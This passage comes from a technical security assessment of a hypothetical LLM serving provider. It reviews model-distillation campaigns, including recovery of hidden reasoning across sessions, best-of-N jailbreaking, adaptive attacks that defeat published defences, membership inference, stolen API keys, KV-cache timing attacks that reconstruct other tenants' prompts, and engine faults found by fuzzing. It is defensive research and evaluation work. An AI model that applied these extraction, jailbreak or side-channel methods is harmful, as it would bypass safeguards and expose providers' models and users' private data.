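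An assessor doesn't have to determine who was responsible. A company can see the volume of traffic and the use of many coordinated accounts in its own logs, so claims about these are more reliable than the attribution. They are also what matters to a small provider, whose attacker is more likely to be a local competitor.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on February 12, describes a smaller campaign, in which attackers used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Google's Gemini model write out its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The prompts covered many tasks in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognized the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributes extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world, and says it saw no direct attacks on its models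 in 2025 by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks.

Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model harder to copy, but attackers keep looking for ways around it. According to Anthropic's September report, one laboratory sent over twelve thousand test requests, each trying a different way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory built a larger campaign on those that worked. Claude returned a coded reference in place of its raw reasoning, and Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered the reasoning by reusing these references in new sessions. Anthropic has since restricted what new API accounts can change in the conversation that precedes the reasoning. Assessors should therefore test whether an API's hidden reasoning stays hidden across several sessions.

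### What a limit on each account can do

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 667 per account. A developer on the hypothetical provider's service could send that many in eleven minutes without exceeding the limit of 60 a minute. Anthropic's later figures allow the same calculation for shorter periods:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
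| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 in one day |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 a day |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 a day |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 a day |

The provider's limit allows 86,400 requests a day, and each account in even the busiest of these campaigns would have used about 1% of that. Lowering the limit enough to stop them would hurt honest customers first. If each of the hospital's 400 clinicians makes 30 requests a day, together they send 12,000 through their shared key, fourteen times as many as an average account sent in Alibaba's campaign.

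Averages can hide a few very busy accounts. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges in the February report came from "hundreds" of accounts, which means at least 3,400 each, and a daily cap might have caught some of those. But an attacker can respond to any cap by opening more accounts. The number needed is

accounts = queries ÷ (daily limit × days)

An attacker who wants 100,000 answers in ten days needs ten accounts if each is limited to 1,000 answers a day, or a hundred if the limit is 100. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how hard it is to open each account. The provider asks only for an email address and a payment card. Anthropic describes a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that used disposable email addresses and virtual cards, which would have satisfied both requirements.

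Price is a weak barrier for similar reasons. NSA, CISA and FBI report that the companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. The price that matters is that of the cheapest access, including trials and flat-rate plans. Per-account limits still help contain mistakes and sudden bursts of traffic, but to detect copying, a provider has to add up traffic across accounts that share a payment method, a network or a style of prompt. Providers also need to monitor how often this grouping wrongly flags honest customers.

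### Searching for inputs that fool the model

In query-based evasion, the attacker changes an input, looks at the model's answer and tries again. This is faster if the API returns confidence scores, because the attacker can see whether each change helped. If it returns only labels, the attacker can use them to train a substitute model and search on that. Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and colleagues did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017). They had a commercial image classifier label 6,400 inputs, trained their own model on the results and used it to design altered images. The commercial model misclassified 84% of them. Copying a model therefore helps with evasion, because the attacker can search on the copy for as long as they like without sending the provider anything.

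With language models, an attacker often wants the model to produce something it should refuse. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price, Lynch and colleagues repeatedly submitted forbidden requests with small random changes. After 10,000 tries per request, they succeeded with 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models are now old, but 10,000 tries is still a realistic number for an attacker, since one developer account on the provider's service could make that many in under three hours.

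Newer defences don't necessarily solve the problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had reported attack success rates close to zero. An assessor should therefore give little weight to a test that uses a fixed list of known attacks. A defence can still make a model a less attractive target. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on extracting cyber capabilities from Fable and moved to models whose safeguards it considered weaker.

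If a service bans accounts after several forbidden requests, an attacker has to limit the number of flagged queries rather than the total. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023), Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr redesigned existing attacks to reduce the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though the new versions often needed many more harmless-looking queries. A test should therefore record both the flagged queries and the total.

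For the law firm, how feasible an attack is depends on who can call its adapter. The other side in a negotiation can't test reworded clauses on it without the firm's key. They can practise on the base model and hope that the same wording works on the adapter, or submit several drafts and watch which clauses the firm's lawyers object to. Submitting drafts allows perhaps five tries, and each one takes days.

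### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference relies on a model finding text it trained on less surprising than similar text it didn't. The usual measure is the average surprise per token,

*s*(*x*) = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens)

for a text *x* of *T* tokens. A low value may only mean that the text is easy to predict, so a better test compares two models. Someone with the hospital's key could calculate *s* for a discharge letter under the base model and again under the hospital's adapter. The adapter will find every letter in the hospital's style less surprising, so what matters is whether the drop is larger than for letters written after the training ended.

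Researchers often measure an attack's success as the probability that it rates a random training record as more likely to be in the training data than a random outside record. Guessing gives 0.5. Attacks have performed poorly on the huge datasets behind base models. Duan, Suri, Mireshghallah and colleagues found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. Hayes and colleagues used much stronger attacks in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), but these stayed below 0.7 in practical conditions.

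Adapters are more exposed than the base model because they train on fewer records, often several times over. Fu, Wang, Gao and colleagues reached an AUC of about 0.9 on fine-tuned models in *Practical Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration* (2023). A reassuring result for the base model is therefore weak evidence about the hospital's adapter.

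Even a good test can be wrong about individuals. Suppose it flags half of the training letters and 5% of the others, and that 20 of the 1,000 letters an attacker tries were in the training data. It will flag 10 of those 20 and 49 of the other 980, so only about one flagged letter in six is a true match. Even a match this uncertain may harm a patient whose employer gets the list.

The number of requests an attacker needs depends on whether the API returns log-probabilities for the tokens of the prompt, which vLLM offers as an option. With the option on, the attacker needs one request per letter for each model. The provider returns log-probabilities only for tokens in the answer, so the attacker would have to work through a 500-token letter one token at a time, which takes 500 requests per model and 1,000 for both. The provider should check that the option is off.

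### Stolen keys and resold access

The attacks on both customers' adapters require someone else's key, which attackers can steal. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described thieves who used stolen cloud credentials to run language models, which could cost the victim over $46,000 a day. Microsoft later took legal action against a group that had stolen customers' keys to its Azure OpenAI service and resold the access, along with tools for producing harmful images.

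In a more recent case, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters obtained a company's AI keys by breaking into its software suppliers. According to Anthropic, they used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. The attacks would have appeared under the company's name, though it had done nothing wrong except trust its suppliers.

If someone with a stolen key added 100 requests a day to the hospital's 12,000, its traffic would rise by less than 1%. If the API returned log-probabilities for prompts, those requests would be enough to test 50 letters a day, or about 1,050 in the three weeks before anyone noticed. Without that option, testing a single letter would take ten days, so the stolen key would threaten a couple of patients instead of about a thousand.

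Resale also harms the customers who buy access. Proxy services use stolen cards and keys to create accounts, and many secretly save their customers' conversations and sell the transcripts. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on conversations from such sellers, and that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. Customers may also be misled about which model they are using. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and returned the answers as if they came from Kimi. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a similar deception on the criminal market, where a service called Xanthorox claimed to be an independent model but ran on commercial APIs.

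Resellers can be honest, and the provider knows of one among its customers. It doesn't know how many people use that account, whether the reseller stores their prompts, or whether one of them is copying the model. The gateway treats them all as a single tenant, which also affects who shares a cache. The provider could ask the reseller to attach to every request a stable, anonymous identifier for the customer who sent it. The provider could then at least cut off one person without cutting off the rest.

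### What the assessor asks

On this evidence, distilling the provider's base model for a narrow task is highly feasible, at a cost of $600 and a little over a day. Recovering its last layer is possible but hardly worth the trouble. Copying or probing either customer's adapter depends almost entirely on stealing a key. The assessor can check each of these judgements by testing the provider's own service:

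| Question | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|
| Is there anything worth copying? | Whether the base model's weights are public, and how much better each adapter does than the base model on its customer's task |
| What does the API really return? | Requests from an ordinary developer account that try every optional field, alone and in combination |
| How many answers make a useful copy? | Students trained on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of the provider's own answers, with the quality measured at each size |
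| How many accounts can one person open? | An attempt to open twenty with the same card, then twenty with different virtual cards |
| How many tries does evasion take? | A test by people who adapt to the defences, with total and flagged queries counted separately |
| Does an adapter reveal its training records? | A membership test on letters known to be in the training data and later letters from the same wards, with the share of false matches reported |
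| Can another tenant call the adapter? | A request for it with every other type of key, including the reseller's |
| How long would a stolen key work? | A drill, agreed with the hospital, that uses its key at a low rate from an unfamiliar network and times both the discovery and the revocation |

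## Assessing leakage between customers through shared caches

The second threat in the provider's register is timing leakage through the cache. A prompt whose beginning is already cached gets its first token sooner, and anyone who sends a prompt can time the answer, so the leakage doesn't depend on a software fault.

Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured the difference on an A100 GPU running a model with seven billion parameters:

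| Length of the repeated text | First token if the text is new | First token if the text is in the cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1,447 tokens | 104.1 ms | 38.7 ms |
| 2,119 tokens | 149.6 ms | 32.8 ms |

The middle column implies that each extra 100 tokens of new text adds about 7 ms. On similar hardware, a match on the hospital's 1,600 tokens of instructions would save over 100 ms, a match on 400 tokens of patient notes about 27 ms, and a match on one block of 16 tokens only about 1 ms.

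If a developer sends a text for the first time and the answer starts as fast as a cached one would, another tenant on the same replica must recently have sent a text with the same beginning. The developer doesn't learn which tenant it was, but the text may make that obvious, for example if it names the hospital that sent it. Some APIs report how many tokens of each prompt came from the cache, which lets an attacker detect a match without timing the response.

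The traces last until the engine reuses the memory. If one of the hypothetical provider's replicas stores 1,000 new blocks a minute during the day (an invented figure), it replaces all 20,480 of its blocks in about 20 minutes. At 100 blocks a minute at night, replacing them takes more than three hours.

### Four kinds of cache

Addagada separates four mechanisms that people call "the cache":

| Cache | When two requests match | What a match reveals | What keeps tenants apart |
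|---|---|---|---|
| Block prefix cache, as in vLLM | They begin with the same tokens, counted in whole blocks | How many blocks are the same | A salt in the first block's hash |
| Radix-tree cache, as in SGLang, which stores prompts as branches of a tree | They begin with the same tokens | The length of the match, to the token | A separate tree for each tenant |
| Exact-response cache | The whole prompt is identical | That someone sent exactly this prompt | A salt in the lookup key |
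| Semantic cache | Their meanings are similar enough | That someone asked about the same thing, in whatever words | A separate index for each tenant |

Caches that store intermediate results shorten prefill. Those that store finished answers skip the model altogether, so the time difference between a hit and a miss is much larger. A semantic cache is the easiest to probe because the attacker doesn't need the exact wording. Salts don't protect it, because they don't make two questions less similar in meaning.

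The provider runs only a block prefix cache. The law firm's workflow orchestrator or the reseller could have its own semantic cache, so the assessor should ask the firm and the reseller.

### Confirming a text and reconstructing one

Confirming that somebody sent a known text is easy. A developer who has a copy of a patient's referral letter and knows the hospital's instructions could check with a single request whether the hospital has just summarized that letter. The cache's block size makes no difference, because the developer already has all the words.

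Reconstructing an unknown text is much harder with a block cache, since the attacker has to guess a whole block before seeing any match. Addagada puts the number of possible 16-token blocks at about 10⁸³ for a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens. There are far fewer possibilities when the text follows a form or template. If the only unknown in a block is an eight-digit patient number, there are 100 million possibilities, or 10,000 if the attacker knows the first four digits. Sending 10,000 guesses would cost about $32. The attacker would still have to detect a time saving of about 1 ms per block, and each guess leaves its own copy in the cache, which makes a second measurement of the same guess unreliable.

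Two studies reconstructed prompts under easier conditions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues, in *I Know What You Asked*, a paper for the NDSS security symposium in February 2025, used the order of the answers. SGLang's scheduler served waiting requests with the longest cached match first, so when an attacker sent several guesses together, the order in which the answers came back showed which guess was right. They simulated other users' traffic on an A100 with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and tried three levels of prior knowledge:

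| What the attacker knew | What the attack recovered | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The template | The user's input, in full or in part | 99% |
| The user's input | The template | 98% |
| Neither | The prompt | 95% |

With a known template, 60 requests were enough to find a person's gender, age, weight and height. The attack works only while the victim's text is still in memory, so whether it is possible depends on memory capacity. Other users' requests and the attacker's own both use up that memory.

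Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, measured response times instead, which works with any scheduler. They detected whether a single token was cached with 99% accuracy, and recovered system prompts with 89% accuracy at an average of 111 requests per token. At that rate, recovering the hospital's instructions would take about 178,000 requests, or two days for one developer account. These figures apply only to caches that match token by token. Song and colleagues proposed sharing text only in groups of several tokens, and according to Addagada, vLLM's current engine no longer accepts blocks of one token. In a semantic cache, Song and colleagues distinguished hits from misses with 81.4% accuracy on one try and 95.4% after five.

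The realistic threat to the provider is therefore that a developer could confirm a guess about what a patient's notes say, or guess short fields in a known form. A developer has little chance of recovering the notes without already knowing some of their text.

### What commercial services did, and what they changed

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a random 5,000-token prompt up to 25 times in a row. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%, and the researchers timed the response. For comparison, they timed entirely new prompts. They took 250 timings of each kind, in random order, and reported caching only if a difference as large as the one they measured had less than a one in 100 million chance of arising without caching.

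Timing tests detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared cached prompts between different customers. A single response time was a less reliable sign of caching than 250 taken together. Measured from the customer's side, it scored between 0.71 and 0.90 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

After Gu and colleagues disclosed their results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) lists the current sharing boundaries at several large providers, and *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds details for OpenAI and Anthropic.

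| Provider | Sharing that the audit found in 2024 | Boundary reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Between all customers for an embedding model; within an organization for GPT-4o mini | Organization |
| Microsoft Azure | Between all customers for the same embedding model; none for GPT-4o mini | Subscription |
| Anthropic | Within an organization | Workspace, a subdivision of an organization; still the organization through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud |
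| Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity, Replicate | Between all customers | Not in either list, so a customer should test |

OpenAI and Azure have therefore restricted cache sharing since the audit, at least for embedding models, and Anthropic now shares caches within a narrower boundary. vLLM added cache salts after the disclosure of CVE-2025-46570, which concerned this leak, but it still shares caches by default.

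### When an attacker can tell hits from misses

A shared cache doesn't always produce a measurable difference. Pennas and colleagues timed hits and misses on several models and found that four conditions matter:

- **Model size:** With half a billion parameters, the difference was negligible because recomputing the text took so little time. With larger models, it showed at shorter lengths.
- **Length of the match:** The difference grew with the amount of text that the engine could skip.
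- **Load:** As requests arrived faster, waiting times hid the difference. At high rates, hits and misses looked almost the same on every model.
- **GPU:** An H100 recomputes text faster than an A100, which leaves less of a gap.

They express all this as one number, the overlap between the two distributions of response times:

overlap = ∫ min(*h*(*t*), *m*(*t*)) d*t*

where *h* and *m* are the probability densities for hits and misses. An overlap of 0 means that every time is clearly one or the other, and 1 means that the distributions are identical. If hits and misses are equally common, an attacker with one measurement can be right at most 1 − overlap/2 of the time, so an overlap of 60% still allows 70% accuracy.

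In their experiment, attacks stopped succeeding above roughly that level. An attacker who can repeat measurements may do better. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) trained a classifier to separate cache hits from misses on an undefended server. It ranked a random hit above a random miss 81% of the time with ten measurements per guess, and 96% of the time with twenty.

Heavy load is not reliable protection, because the attacker chooses when to measure. The hypothetical provider is busy at noon but quiet at three in the morning, when the timings are clearest and cached text lasts longest. A small model isn't safe either if the scheduler prioritises requests that match cached text. In Yan and Zhang's tests, an attack based on response times succeeded on 92.4% of targets with a 14-billion-parameter model but only 6.2% with a 1.8-billion-parameter model. An attack based on the order of the answers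 succeeded on about 68% with either model.

### Gateways that merge their customers

A company that resells access to a model can undo the separation between customers that the model's provider enforces. Its customers have separate accounts with the reseller, but their requests all reach the provider under one key, so the customers share one cache.

Sun and colleagues tested five open-source gateways connected to OpenAI and Anthropic. None gave each customer a separate key to the provider by default. When two customers shared a key, one could detect text that the other had sent. This happened on all five gateways and with both providers' models.

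The next test covered OpenRouter, a large commercial reseller, using 28 closed models from its weekly rankings. Twelve models, which received 33.7% of the sample's traffic, leaked between accounts on at least one route. One didn't leak on the route tested, 11 gave inconclusive results, and four weren't tested. On one route, leakage occurred in all five trials using OpenRouter's own keys and in none of the five using keys supplied by customers.

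On one commercial route, Sun and colleagues recovered eight unknown words in a row. They made this easy by allowing only four possible words at each position, and the experiment took 258 requests. With 2,048 possible words per position, the same method would take 98,370 requests. The route also reported the exact number of cached tokens, while some others rounded to blocks of 128.

A gateway can lose a customer's identity at any step. In one version of the Sub2API gateway, the connector for Grok models gave each customer a separate cache, but the general connector for OpenAI-style requests didn't. In another test, a second gateway further along the route overwrote the identity that the first had attached. A reseller can't always fix this by buying more keys. OpenAI separates caches by organization and doesn't sell extra organizations through self-service, and Anthropic limits each organization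 to 100 workspaces.

The hypothetical provider has the same problem with its own reseller. If it gives each account its own salt, the reseller's customers will all share one and can still test for each other's prompts. The provider could solve this by requesting anonymous customer identifiers from the reseller and including them in the salt. The hospital's 400 clinicians also share a key, so a nurse could check whether a colleague had summarized a particular letter. The hospital may accept this risk, but it should know about it.

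### Separate caches for each tenant

The most direct remedy is to stop tenants from matching each other's text. Addagada's design, KVGov, calculates each tenant's salt as

salt = HMAC(secret key, tenant identifier)

where HMAC is a standard function that nobody can compute without the key. The gateway takes the identifier from the login and not from the request. Sun and colleagues showed why this matters: when customers could choose their own cache label, two who chose the same one shared a cache again.

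Calculating the salt adds about 1.3 microseconds per request. Most of the overhead comes from tenants no longer being able to reuse each other's text, and estimates of it vary widely. Yan and Zhang found that isolation raised the median time to first token by 44 to 46% on a 14-billion-parameter model. Sun and colleagues calculated that it would make prompts 2.29 to 3.14 times as expensive for coding agents, whose requests all start with the same long public instructions. Pennas and colleagues found almost no overhead in a workload they built so that users repeated only their own prompts.

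An operator can use its own traffic to estimate how much extra computation salts would require. Suppose that of every 1,000 prompt tokens, 600 come from the cache, including 30 from text that another tenant sent. With salts, the engine has to compute 430 tokens instead of 400, or 7.5% more. If 300 of the 600 came from other tenants, it would have to compute 75% more. Hits between users were rare in the Alibaba traces, which suggests an increase closer to 7.5%. The hospital would lose nothing, because it would still reuse the 100 blocks of its own instructions.

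Isolation also uses more memory. If 40 of the provider's developers used the same coding agent with 8,000 tokens of public instructions, one shared copy of those instructions would take 500 blocks, while 40 separate copies would take 20,000, nearly a whole replica's cache.

A compromise is to share the public instructions and apply the salt from the first private token onwards. Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests through a model of this arrangement and found that it cost 1.7 to 2.5% more than full sharing and exposed no private text. Addagada estimates that a similar scheme would keep 93% of the benefit of caching for a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones. But vLLM's salt applies from the first block, so the provider would have to modify the engine. The provider would also have to decide which text is public, and the hospital's instructions shouldn't count as public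 merely because they contain no patient data.

### Sharing with restrictions

Three other designs keep a common cache and try to prevent only the harmful uses. *SafeKV* classifies each prompt and isolates the sensitive ones. It first applies rules that look for things like names and account numbers, then uses a small language model and, if necessary, the main model.

Pennas and colleagues object that SafeKV's approach is slow and that its classifier misses indirect statements such as "I pick up insulin weekly". Because SafeKV's code isn't public, they built their own version, which protected 96.95% of prompts containing secrets. It performed poorly when its small model shared a GPU with the main model, but much better when the small model had a separate GPU. Yan and Zhang add that a sensitive prompt wrongly labelled as safe is completely exposed, and that labelling prompts "sensitive" needlessly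 makes honest users wait.

*CacheSolidarity*, by Pennas and colleagues, restricts sharing based on who reuses cached text, not on what the text says. The first time a second user matches someone's cached text, the system marks the place where the match ended. After that, other users can reuse the text up to the mark but not the owner's text beyond it. Pennas and colleagues object to full isolation because it slows everyone down, even when nobody could tell cache hits from misses. Their system can therefore switch itself off when the timings of hits and misses overlap enough. It achieved up to 70% more cache reuse than isolation and came within 5 to 10% of the performance of unrestricted sharing.

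It protected 96.12% of prompts in the same test. The exceptions are secrets in the first block and secrets that the attacker guesses correctly on the first try. The designers consider these cases rare, but their figures are for an attacker who has to guess. The developer with a copy of the referral letter doesn't have to guess and needs only one try. The designers recommend full isolation for applications that need absolute security.

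*Mirage*, by Yan and Zhang, lets all users reuse everything in the cache and hides cache hits by delaying answers. It counts how many different continuations each user tries after a sensitive prompt beginning. With the default setting, the first continuation passes at normal speed, but a second one soon afterwards triggers a delay that makes every answer look like a slow cache miss. The gateway delays the whole stream of tokens equally, because Yan and Zhang found that the gaps between later tokens also distinguish hits from misses. The GPU keeps working during the delay. In a test with a Llama model under heavy load, Mirage handled about 1.6 times as many requests as cache isolation.

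Pennas and colleagues object to delays in general because the cache remains shared, and attackers have often found ways to amplify small timing differences. Mirage leaves a small timing difference. A classifier with 20 measurements per guess scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, and one that used the timing of the whole answer scored up to 0.63 on the largest model. Hiding response times also doesn't help if the API reports the number of cached tokens.

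A bigger problem for the provider is that Mirage keeps a separate count for each logged-in user. Someone with 40 developer accounts would get 40 guesses at full speed. Mirage puts all anonymous users under one count, and the provider could do the same with self-registered developers, though this would occasionally delay honest ones.

| Method | Measured or modelled cost | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
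| A salt for each tenant | From almost nothing to about three times the prompt cost, depending on how much text tenants have in common | Users behind the same salt |
| Shared public text, salt for the rest | 1.7–2.5% more, modelled by Sun and colleagues | Private text that someone labels public |
| SafeKV | Small if the classifier has its own GPU | About 3% of prompts with secrets in the test by Pennas and colleagues |
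| CacheSolidarity | Within 5–10% of unrestricted sharing | Secrets in the first block; a correct first guess |
| Mirage | Within 1.5% of unrestricted sharing on public prompts; 418 ms instead of 150 ms to the first token during an attack | One guess per user at full speed; a small timing difference |

Most of these figures come from the designers of one of the systems, and neither CacheSolidarity nor Mirage includes the other in its comparison. Addagada tested KVGov's protection only in simulation, where the attacks were bound to fail because salted blocks can't match. The case for salts depends on that reasoning, which is stronger evidence than a measured success rate as long as every request carries the right salt.

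### A test for an operator

Sun and colleagues use a four-request test that an operator can run with two of its own accounts. The request text should be random, never used before, and long enough for the cache to store.

1. A sends the text.
2. B sends the same text.
3. A sends it again.
4. B sends a different random text of the same length.

The operator then reads how many tokens of each prompt came from the cache:

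| Cached tokens in requests 1 to 4 | Meaning |
|---|---|
| None, many, many, none | B can detect what A sent |
| None, none, many, none | The cache works, and B didn't match A's text |
| None, none, none, none | The test shows nothing, because there is no sign that the cache stored the text |
| Many in request 1 or 4 | The text wasn't new, or the counter measures something else |

CacheSolidarity and Mirage (at its default setting) would both fail this test because each lets the first matching request through. That result is fair if the threat is someone confirming a known document.

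If the engine reports no token counts, the operator can compare response times as Gu and colleagues did, preferably on a quiet server, since a slow first token can also mean that the server is short of memory. Timing tests can easily miss a leak if the supposedly new prompts are already in the cache, because responses to both groups of prompts will then be fast. Addagada therefore checked the server's counters and accepted a result only if fewer than 5% of cache lookups for the new prompts were hits.

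### Reading a negative result

An operator hopes for the result in the table's second row, but getting it once proves little. The provider has six replicas with separate caches. If its router picked a replica at random, B's request would reach the one that handled A's first request only one time in six. Even if customers fully shared each cache, ten trials would all miss about 16% of the time. The operator should send all four requests to the same replica and check the logs to confirm that they went there.

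The number of trials also matters. In one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, customers on different keys had no cache hits in three trials, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 71%. It takes about 300 trials without a hit to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

Testing from outside is weaker still. Gu and colleagues detected no caching at DeepSeek, although DeepSeek had announced that it cached prompts. Their method works only if cached prompts are processed measurably faster, so a negative result can mean that the cache is off, that the test missed it, or that the speed difference was too small to detect.

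A negative result also covers only the route tested. The provider should repeat the test between the hospital and a developer, between two of the reseller's customers, and between two users who share the hospital's key. It should then repeat these tests with streaming, retries and any backup servers. If the hospital and the developer pass but the reseller's customers fail, the salts work, and the provider has attached them to the wrong identity.

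## Assessing interference between requests processed together

Cache salts stop tenants from matching each other's text, but their requests are still processed in the same batch. Each request should get the answer it would have got alone. It may not if the engine mishandles overlapping requests, if the model's design makes one request's output depend on the others, or if someone has altered the model to copy data between requests.

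None of the four entries in the provider's register covers this, so the assessor adds a fifth and assigns it to the engine team.

### How GRIEF looks for engine faults

*Fuzzing* means giving a program large numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for failures. Most fuzzers vary one input at a time. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, present GRIEF, the University of Maryland's tool, which varies a whole timed sequence of requests:

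1. It starts with a sequence that fixes when each request arrives, how long it is and which adapter it uses.
2. It shifts the timing, adds or removes requests and cancellations, or joins parts of two sequences.
3. It runs the result on a live server and watches for timeouts, slow first tokens, wrong answers and memory that the engine doesn't free.
4. It keeps the sequences that strain the server most and varies them further.
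5. It replays suspicious sequences under controlled conditions to rule out harmless causes.

The last step is necessary because answers vary even on a healthy server. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the same prompt can produce different answers even at *temperature* 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. One reason is that the GPU may add numbers in a different order when the batch has a different shape. This changes the rounding, which can determine which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

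GRIEF therefore finds the first token at which the replay differs from the original answer and calculates

Δ = log *p*(replay's token) − log *p*(original token)

using the replay's probabilities. If the two tokens had probabilities of 41% and 40%, Δ is about 0.02 and rounding could explain the change. If they had 90% and 0.1%, Δ is 6.8 and something else went wrong.

### What it found

The paper, from May 2026, reports 15 vulnerabilities, one fewer than Brachfeld counted in July. Developers had already confirmed ten, but only two of the eventual four CVEs existed. The paper's breakdown by type covers 13:

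| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted answers or broken isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown of other requests | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Zhao and colleagues studied one example of each type in detail. To see how a corrupted KV cache affects users, they gave a model arithmetic problems with known answers. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times beside an ordinary request, and ten times beside a request that triggered the fault. In one problem, a mother receives 24 baby outfits, then 48, then 15. The model always answered 87 when the problem ran alone, but always answered 63 beside the triggering request because it left out the first 24. Its explanation still read fluently. The same fault could cause a summary of patient notes to omit a drug.

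The attacker couldn't choose what the wrong answer would be. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the trigger's text with unrelated text, the corrupted answers stayed exactly the same, so the example also doesn't show one user's words reaching another. Brachfeld mentions misdelivered prompts, but the paper contains no comparable experiment on how often this happens or what text gets through.

In the slowdown example, eight clients used a vLLM server normally while a ninth kept sending one type of valid request, with never more than one open at a time. Before the attack, the median time to first token was 12 ms. During the 47-minute attack, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, with a median wait of 19 seconds. The server reported no errors and recovered as soon as the attack stopped.

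An endless answer normally slows other users by only a few percent, but this request added work to the CPU loop that hands batches to the GPU. The operating system kept interrupting that loop, so the GPU sat idle and every request waited. The provider's limits on each account wouldn't have helped, but refusing optional request settings that no tenant needs might help.

The crash occurred in SGLang when the cache was under pressure, prompts had very different lengths, and a burst of requests arrived for the base model and two adapters. The scheduler no longer tracked correctly which adapters were loaded and built an invalid batch. GRIEF found this in about two minutes, and a replay crashed a fresh server in ten seconds. The same conditions could arise without an attacker, for example during heavy traffic at a provider that serves a base model alongside adapters for a hospital and a law firm.

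### Which faults have been fixed

The corrupted-answer fault has the identifier CVE-2026-7141. On May 1, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, recommended installing a patch. By August 25, GCVE (2026), another public database, listed the vulnerability as disputed and noted that the proposed patch hadn't worked, so an operator who installed it in May would have been wrong to consider the fault fixed.

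The dispute is about whether the fault exists. A third party quoted in the GCVE entry suggests that harmless rounding explains the different answers. However, the answers stayed stable beside an ordinary request, where rounding could also have changed them. But if leftover data from the trigger had corrupted the answers, different trigger texts should have had different effects, and they didn't. Rounding could explain both results if the ordinary request and the trigger gave the batch different shapes. Repeating the experiment in vLLM's *batch-invariant* mode, which is meant to remove this source of variation, would be a good way to test whether rounding is the cause.

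Zhao and colleagues tested vLLM 0.18.0 and 0.19.0 and SGLang 0.5.10.post1. They don't name a version that fixes any of the three examples, and neither they nor Brachfeld identifies the other CVEs by number. An operator can't assume that a newer version is safe and has to test it.

Contributors have also reported related faults in vLLM's code:

- A proposed change to vLLM concerns prompts of different lengths that the engine processes at the same time. The table that tells the engine where each request's cache blocks are could keep entries from an earlier request. A test that reproduced the problem gave differing answers in 11 of 200 runs.
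- AbhiOnGithub, in *[Bugfix] Fix TOCTOU race in KV block allocator causing prefix-cache block theft*, describes a timing fault that lets one request take over another's cached block, so that text bleeds between them.
- factnn (2026), in *[Bugfix] Fix prompt_logprobs non-determinism with prefix caching (issue #42019)*, found that the log-probabilities returned for a prompt could include values from an earlier request. The provider has another reason, then, to keep that option off.

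These are proposals by individual contributors, and the second and third were still awaiting approval when last checked. The assessor should look up their current status before choosing an engine version.

### Models whose output depends on the batch

Some models let requests affect each other even on a faultless engine. A *mixture-of-experts* model has several alternative sub-networks, called experts, in some of its layers and sends each token through only a few of them. Some implementations limit how many tokens an expert can take from one batch, so that no expert gets too much of the work:

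capacity = *k* × *C* × (tokens in the batch) / *n*

where *n* is the number of experts, *k* is the number that each token uses, and *C* is the slack allowed for uneven demand. Mixtral, an open model, has eight experts per layer and uses two per token. With 96 tokens in the batch and a slack of 1.6, each expert would take 38. Once an expert is full, later tokens skip it or go to another, so a stranger's tokens can change which experts process yours.

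In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) changed a model's answer to one request by controlling the other seven in its batch. The seven requests filled one expert until it dropped a token from the eighth, which asked for 1 + 1. The model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1. Before the attack, the model gave the right answer a probability of only 26%, so a small effect was enough to change the result. The attack failed when the slack was 2 or more.

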